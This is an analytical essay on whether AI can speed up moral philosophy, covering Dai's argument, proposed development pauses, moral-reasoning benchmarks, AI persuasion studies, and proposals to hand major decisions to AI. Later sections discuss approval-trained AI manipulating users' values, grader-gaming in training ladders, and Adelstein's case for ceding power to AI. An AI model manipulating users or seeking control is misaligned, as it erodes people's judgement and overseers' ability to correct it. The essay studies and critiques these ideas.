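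### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

In 2019 Dai set out what he called the argument from philosophical difficulty. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. Assuming everything else about AI goes well, he listed five ways in which humanity might get them:

1. People solve all the important problems in advance and build the answers into AI.
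2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI, which then solves the problems.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or simulates people who do it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AI.
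5. AI systems stay under their users' control. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI keeps them and their share of the universe safe until someone finds the answers.

Dai had thought of the first three himself. Other people suggested the long reflection and user-controlled AI, which made him slightly more optimistic. But he thought human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordination made any of these routes hard to follow without something going wrong.

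Solving every philosophical question in advance looks hopeless on present evidence, since philosophers have not agreed on the big questions and AI is advancing quickly. Understanding philosophical reasoning might take decades, by Dai's own estimate. AI that learns from people may also learn their mistakes. A long reflection would need the whole world to cooperate and would face the difficulties that Hanson and Stocker raised. User-controlled AI would work only if enough users cared about philosophy, nobody manipulated them, and no disaster happened while they were thinking.

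Still, only one of the five routes has to succeed. If each had an independent 20% chance, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. But the routes are probably not independent, because a race between companies or countries could block several at once. In that case, most of the danger comes from the race, and slowing it down might do more good than further work on any single route.

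Dai's argument also doesn't establish how much value would be lost. If a third of users eventually found the right answers and kept their share of the universe, the future might keep at least a third of its value. Dai gives good reasons to expect some loss, but they are compatible with a loss of 5% or 95%.

In a later exchange, he made a stronger claim, that AI would be "much better at creating new philosophical problems" than at solving them, even if it did what its users wanted. He gave several examples of such problems:

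- People might lock in their values too early, or let them drift.
- They might give up too much to other agents through mistakes in bargaining.
- They might be drawn into "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other does.
- Creating AI might itself be wrong, or might leave people with costly obligations to it.
- AI systems might contain minds that suffer without anyone noticing.
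- People with mistaken values might deliberately do terrible things on an astronomical scale.

A researcher then working at OpenAI replied that the answers might be fairly objective and easy for smart AI systems to see. If so, people would only need to make honest systems, proceed cautiously and ask the right questions. But the researcher was less than 50% confident that the problem could wait for such systems. Dai answered that humanity had already created serious philosophical problems with nuclear weapons and farmed animals, and could not solve them by asking smart, honest humans, because philosophers disagree.

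Dai accepted that his specific arguments for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy were not very strong, and relied mostly on the principle that we should worry until we see good reasons not to. Christiano presumed the reverse, that errors are not astronomically harmful until someone shows that they are. Neither presumption quantifies the gap, but Dai's is easier to defend for irreversible decisions. When another commenter asked why bad philosophy was more pressing than bad economic policy, which can look just as convincing, Dai replied that societies can probably recover from bad economic policy.

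### Leaving the questions to aligned AI

The opposing view is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, would give humanity centuries to think before making any critical choice. Christiano rejected an older argument that building AI would lock in people's answers to many philosophical questions, so they must answer them first. His act-based agents would let users postpone the questions. Another participant in the discussion suggested that AI could aim at whatever a long philosophical inquiry would conclude, and that simulated people might carry out the inquiry after the AI was built.

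If simulated people or AI systems think a hundred times faster than humans, they could do two centuries of thinking in two calendar years. They could also work in large numbers, although a thousand philosophers can't do a thousand years of thinking in one year if each step depends on the last. With the growth model's exponent of 0.75, a thousand times as much effort would speed up progress about 180-fold at first, but nobody has measured the exponent for philosophy.

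This works only if the critical choices are made after the thinking is done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons why some of them won't be. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power before anyone has AI wise enough to help prevent it. New institutions can take years to build, however good the advice. Leaders may also ignore advice they dislike, as they often do now.

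Some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both could agree in advance to share. Once one had won, it would have no reason to agree.

If AI systems do centuries of thinking about which minds matter, they may be among the minds in question. People would then have to decide how to treat these systems before the question was answered, and could do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

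The view is more convincing for space settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, or at least not without widespread approval. Society could then use AI to think about how to divide space before anyone claimed it. If governments could enforce the agreement, postponing this decision would lose almost nothing on a cosmic scale.

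### The case for a long pause

Dai does not expect such piecemeal measures to be enough. He thinks that without a pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, humanity will probably fail to reduce at least one major risk to an acceptable level, even if it avoids an AI takeover. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness. Defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require metaphilosophy. And the economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists. A pause would remove that last problem only if people used the time to find another way to develop AI or decided not to build it.

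MacAskill supports slowing down, especially pausing when AI reaches human level, but he disagrees about how the benefits grow with time. He expects each extra month to help less than the one before, so that the benefits grow no faster than the logarithm of the time. If they grow logarithmically, stretching the fastest phase of AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to 20, and would be far easier.

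Dai answered that a good outcome may require solving several problems. He compared f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the length of a pause in years and f is the chance of solving one problem, the fourth power is the chance of solving four independent problems.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
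| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first for a single problem, but slightly more than the first for all four. With four problems, each extra year adds more than the last until the tenth, and less after that. With eight, the yearly gains start to shrink after 20 years. Dai also thought a long pause would allow time to enhance human intelligence, and that humanity might reach a threshold of good judgement beyond which it would handle AI well.

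His example supports a long pause, but a short one would still help. With four problems, the first year raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points and the tenth by about 3. The case for pausing for decades also weakens if solving three of the four problems would preserve most of the future's value.

Dai acknowledged that many people alive now would die during a pause before they could benefit from AI, and that someone who gives little weight to future people would support a pause only if they thought the danger was high. He saw research on ageing as one way to make a pause more acceptable. Other participants doubted that any achievable pause would be long enough, or that even decades would be enough to solve problems people have worked on for centuries.

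### What 60 to 90 days could buy

Current proposals are much more modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to improve alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted the time for better operations, alignment, testing and research into how models work internally. That list did not include moral philosophy, though aligning AI with human values raises some of the same questions.

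*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026) still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the period.

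The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the rule's likely effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. In the median result, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5–5 months. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company continued it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland stresses that the results are highly uncertain.

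The rule would therefore lengthen the time between the two milestones by roughly 1.5–3 months. If the milestones would otherwise be six months apart, that is an increase of 25–50%, which on MacAskill's logarithmic scale is as valuable as adding 2.5–5 years to a ten-year transition. If they would otherwise be three years apart, the same delay adds only 4–8%.

Under the rule as Amodei words it, a company could still use the new model for moral philosophy while it waited. It could also use the model to develop other technologies, so the rule would slow AI research without stopping other changes in the world.

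A few months might be enough to discover that a model is dangerous or to brief a government on an upcoming decision, but not to negotiate most treaties, let alone settle population ethics, on which philosophers have disagreed for decades. Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's cooperation. He bases this on the difficulty of aligning superintelligent AI, so a need for better moral philosophy would be an additional reason for delay.

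Christiano's figures can roughly illustrate what the delay is worth for philosophy alone. Suppose irreversible decisions are delayed by 2–5 months, as the AI milestones are. At the ordinary human pace, that is at most about 2% of a doubling and saves no more than 0.04% of the future's value. If AI did sound philosophical work a hundred times faster than people, the same delay would allow for 17–42 years of thought and could save up to about 4%. Almost all the philosophical value of a short delay therefore depends on how good AI is at philosophy and whether people can judge how good it is.

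## Whether AI can speed up philosophy

Dai has allowed that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs few experiments. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, again writing as Bentham's Bulldog, adds an argument from evolution. People know many things that no observation can confirm, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not spring up five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Humans gained some philosophical ability as a by-product of natural selection for general intelligence, without any selection for true philosophical beliefs. AI developers could aim at that ability directly, and could use huge amounts of AI labour to find better ways to do it. Adelstein puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but he gives no date.

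The argument from evolution shows that philosophical ability can arise without direct training, but not how much will arise. Humans have this ability and still disagree about most of the big questions. Adelstein also considers whether an AI that feels nothing could understand why pain is bad. It might learn the relevant intuitions from human writing. If it can't, Adelstein's suggestion is to build conscious AI to do the moral thinking.

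### Answers that nobody can check

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Software confirmed every step of some of the proofs, so mathematicians didn't have to trust the system that found them. Philosophy has no such software. A commenter under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) asked readers to imagine AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and then giving a convincing answer to the hard problem of consciousness. A mathematical proof can be correct even if it convinces no one, but people would have little basis for judging the answer about consciousness except how convincing they found it.

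This difference affects training. To improve a model at mathematics or coding, a developer can have it attempt problems millions of times, check the results with a program, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. In philosophy, a person or another model has to judge the answers, so training reinforces whatever the grader rates highly. Companies also have less reason to try. They can sell code and new drugs, but few customers would pay for a better theory of population ethics unless an unsolved philosophical problem were delaying something they wanted to buy.

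Dai also thinks philosophy is exceptional because nobody has an account of good philosophical reasoning comparable to the explicit, sometimes formal, accounts for mathematics and science. Solomonoff induction, for example, defines an ideal method of predicting data, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, methods that automate the other sciences may work for philosophy too. But a false view of which beings matter, unlike a false theory in physics, may never lead to a prediction that fails.

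How much AI can speed up philosophy depends on whether good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. In most fields, checking an answer is easier than finding it. In chess, though, confirming that a move is the best available can be as hard as finding it. Philosophy may be like chess, because an argument is sound only if it survives every objection, and each reply leads to new ones.

### What current models can do

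Most of the evidence concerns everyday or professional moral dilemmas. For *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote marking schemes for 1,000 such dilemmas. Each scheme lists an average of 23 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, weighted by importance. An AI judge then used the schemes to mark the written reasoning of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas.

The models met 72–86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. They did worse on the criteria about weighing considerations logically. The best model, Qwen3-235B, met 65% of these, while GPT-5 met 52%, Claude Opus 4.1 43% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27%. Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests did not predict scores on this test. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria.

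The test can't measure whether a model reaches the right answer, and its designers did not intend it to. When they asked experts to write strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same cases, the two sets received similar scores (0.53 and 0.55).

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make models look worse than they are, because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. They had models write lists of criteria for 100 of the cases and used the same AI judge to count how many of the philosophers' points those lists included.

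| Model | Score for the model's essay | Philosophers' points covered in the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 83% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 86% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |

In another comparison, with 11 larger models, points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' essay scores by 18 points on average.

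These results are good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a familiar kind of dilemma, but weaker evidence that they have good judgement. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list-writing task hardly distinguishes weak models from strong ones. Philosophers who disagree about population ethics mostly know the same considerations but weigh them differently.

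Studies comparing models with people have had similar results. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral vignettes. They warn that such tests may greatly overestimate the models, because the vignettes' writers have already picked out the relevant facts. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Dillion and colleagues in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, and another study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

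Few tests cover philosophy outside ethics. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that separates understanding a theory of law from applying it to cases. The first *AI Philosophy Competition* will be a more direct test. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI, on any philosophical topic, with a report on how they produced them. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the panel leans towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect models to do better.

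Until then, there are mostly individual opinions. Adelstein thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but somewhat worse than PhD students and professional philosophers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, says that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs", and that a human author is therefore some evidence that a text deserves attention. One commenter objected that both halves of that claim are open to challenge. Another had no confidence that difficult passages by Claude made sense, but had always assumed that difficult passages by human authors would be worth the effort. If many readers feel this way, good philosophy by AI could go unread.

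Adelstein expects models to surpass the best human philosophers to some degree, but thinks this alone would probably leave most of the future's value out of reach. The best philosophers have not converged on the hardest questions, and slightly better ones might not either.

### Two proposals for training AI philosophers

Adelstein describes two ways to go further. One is a ladder, which relies on people being able to recognise philosophy better than their own:

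1. Human philosophers design tests and grade models on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach.
2. Developers use the grades to train models that reason somewhat better than the philosophers do.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers run several ladders separately and trust the answers on which they converge.

The ladder fails if graders reward work that only looks like good philosophy, since later generations would learn to produce more of it and might reward it when they grade. As an illustration, if each step had a 95% chance of improving real ability, the chance that ten steps in a row would all do so is only about 60%. At some point, graders may also be unable to recognise better work, as a weak chess player can't tell a grandmaster's best move from the second best. In an interview for Forethought, Moorhouse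 doubted that models grading models would work as well as this plan requires.

Reasoning might also improve without converging on one answer. Adelstein accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. If five models each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and all five agree, the chance that they are right is 88%. If they always agree because they learned from the same texts, the chance is still 60%.

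The other proposal comes from Carl Shulman, and Adelstein considers it arguably the most promising. It tests ways of forming beliefs where there are known answers:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems, each with different rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another might prefer simple general principles.
2. They compare the systems on checkable questions in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
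3. They put the uncheckable questions to the systems that did best, and perhaps combine their answers.

This method avoids the ladder's dependence on graders' taste, but it assumes that whatever works on checkable questions also works on the rest. Adelstein admits that this may be false. Success in science may depend mainly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions. Adelstein replies that if this method fails, it is hard to see what could assure us of the answers. Even so, the best available method could still be too unreliable for an irreversible decision.

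The plan also gives no way to choose between systems that differ only on questions whose answers can't be checked. For example, two systems could forecast elections equally well even if only one of them counts the welfare of possible future people. *MoReBench* also found no link between mathematical and moral scores, which is a small reason to doubt the plan, though the test measures thoroughness more than truth.

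The two methods would be more informative together than alone because they have different weaknesses. If a ladder that began with human philosophers reached the same surprising view of population ethics as a system chosen for its forecasting, their agreement would be real evidence for that view. If they disagreed, people would at least know not to act irreversibly on either answer.

### Persuasion and truth

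Even an AI system that does what its users want could damage their ability to think. If a user asks for arguments about what to value, a system trained on people's approval might offer whatever people find convincing. The user's values could then change in a way the user is happy with. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because it also affects the judgement people would need to notice it.

Evidence already suggests that AI's moral advice can influence people without giving good reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced people's answers with or without an argument.

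*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of AI persuasion. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a neutral chat.

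| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

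AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker under these limits.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Changing your mind after talking to an AI therefore doesn't establish that the AI was right. The study does not show that AI misleads people more than humans do, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less.

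Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had volunteered for a survey and talked about policy with an AI or a stranger for a median of 14 minutes. An AI adviser that people consult every day about what to value might have a more lasting effect, or people might learn to distrust it.

The finding about length matters for the ladder because graders may reward quantity if an argument seems stronger just because it contains more claims. Philosophers with time to check the claims should do better than survey participants, but nobody can read everything a very productive AI system writes.

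Graders could also reject a correct answer because it seems strange, a danger Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed in the Forethought interview. Developers who train away every answer that people find weird may end up with AI that only repeats conventional morality. A society worried about manipulation might deliberately build such AI, and then lose the chance to correct its deepest mistakes.

### Who should decide

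People have proposed solving metaphilosophy first, keeping humans in charge with AI as an adviser, or handing major decisions to AI that reflects on morality. These proposals differ in how much they would improve the best available understanding of moral and philosophical questions, and in how many decisions would follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of decisions follow the best understanding and lose 2% of the future's value per doubling, while the rest lose 10%.

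| Situation | State-of-the-art loss | Share of decisions that follow the best understanding | All-errors loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 20% | 8.4% |
| AI finds better answers | 0.5% | 20% | 8.1% |
| More people follow existing answers | 2% | 60% | 5.2% |
| Better answers and more followers | 0.5% | 60% | 4.3% |
| AI with the better answers decides everything | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

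In the second row, AI removes three-quarters of the state-of-the-art loss, but the world is hardly better off. If nobody followed the best understanding, even a perfect theory would leave the all-errors loss at 10%.

Dai would prefer that people understand philosophical reasoning before relying on AI to do it, with a long pause in AI development to give them time. The best argument for this is the one he gave Christiano, that understanding philosophical reasoning would address both losses at once. It would also help people tell an honest argument from a manipulative one.

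The main objection is that the work may take decades. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worries that a movement to solve such problems would make people overconfident unless its members say early that there may not be enough time without a long pause. There may not even be a single correct method to find. The work doesn't reduce the all-errors loss until it succeeds, and without a pause, AI could make important decisions permanent before then. A more modest project, such as learning to detect a few common kinds of bad argument, could help sooner.

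Humans could stay in charge and start using AI advice immediately. They could reject bad advice, compare several systems and reverse a policy that went wrong, and the advice might still prevent their worst mistakes. Dai would fall back on a version of this if there is no pause. He thinks humans are terrible at high-level strategy as well as philosophy, so he would want AI to tell people which questions they should be asking. He adds that someone would still have to get leaders and the public to notice the answers and trust them.

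In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Adelstein argues that people would ignore the advice they most needed. They already correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so the remaining errors are the ones they are most reluctant to give up. If AI concluded that the suffering of wild animals or digital minds required drastic changes, most people would probably carry on as before, much as many who think eating meat is wrong still eat it. On this view, AI advice would greatly reduce the state-of-the-art loss but only slightly reduce the all-errors loss. That seems too pessimistic about advice that requires little sacrifice, such as a warning against making a treaty permanent. The persuasion experiments also suggest that AI could change many minds, but they don't show that it would change them for the better.

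Adelstein would rather hand most major decisions to AI, once it meets several conditions. People would need strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, is good at philosophy, and has stable preferences but can still change its mind. It would also have to be far more intelligent than humans and to have proved itself in smaller roles, such as running a company. Humans could keep the solar system and run it as they liked. At best, this would nearly eliminate the adoption gap, because the AI would act on its own best understanding and could keep up with rapid change. The all-errors loss would then fall to about the level of the state-of-the-art loss.

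The main objection is that people can't yet verify the most important condition, that AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. Adelstein suggests surveying philosophers and designing benchmarks, but this brings back all the problems of grading. A system with subtly wrong values could pass and then apply its mistake everywhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to fear this in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He argues that AI will have to extend concepts such as honesty and harm to situations unlike any it has seen, and that doing so safely depends on reasoning in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which may have no objective standard behind them.

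Adelstein proposes reducing the risk by requiring models from several companies to agree and by giving humans a legal way to take power back. Both would help, but similar training could give the models the same blind spot, and a legal right would do little against a system that controls the police and the economy. Handing over power also requires people's consent, and those who reject AI's moral advice seem unlikely to give it. Adelstein replies that they might hand over power gradually because AI is competent, as a chief executive hands over to a more capable successor with somewhat different values.

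Suppose handing over power has a 10% chance of destroying half the future's value, and otherwise works as in the last row of the table. In the first doubling, the expected loss is about 5.5%, more than the 4.3% with good advice that people follow 60% of the time. Over ten doublings, however, handing over immediately loses 9.6% and relying on advice throughout loses 36%, because human errors recur while the risk from handing over comes only once. Relying on advice for one doubling and then handing over loses 9.0% if the extra testing lowers the chance of disaster to 1%. If testing lowers it only to 5%, the loss is 10.8%, which is worse than handing over immediately.
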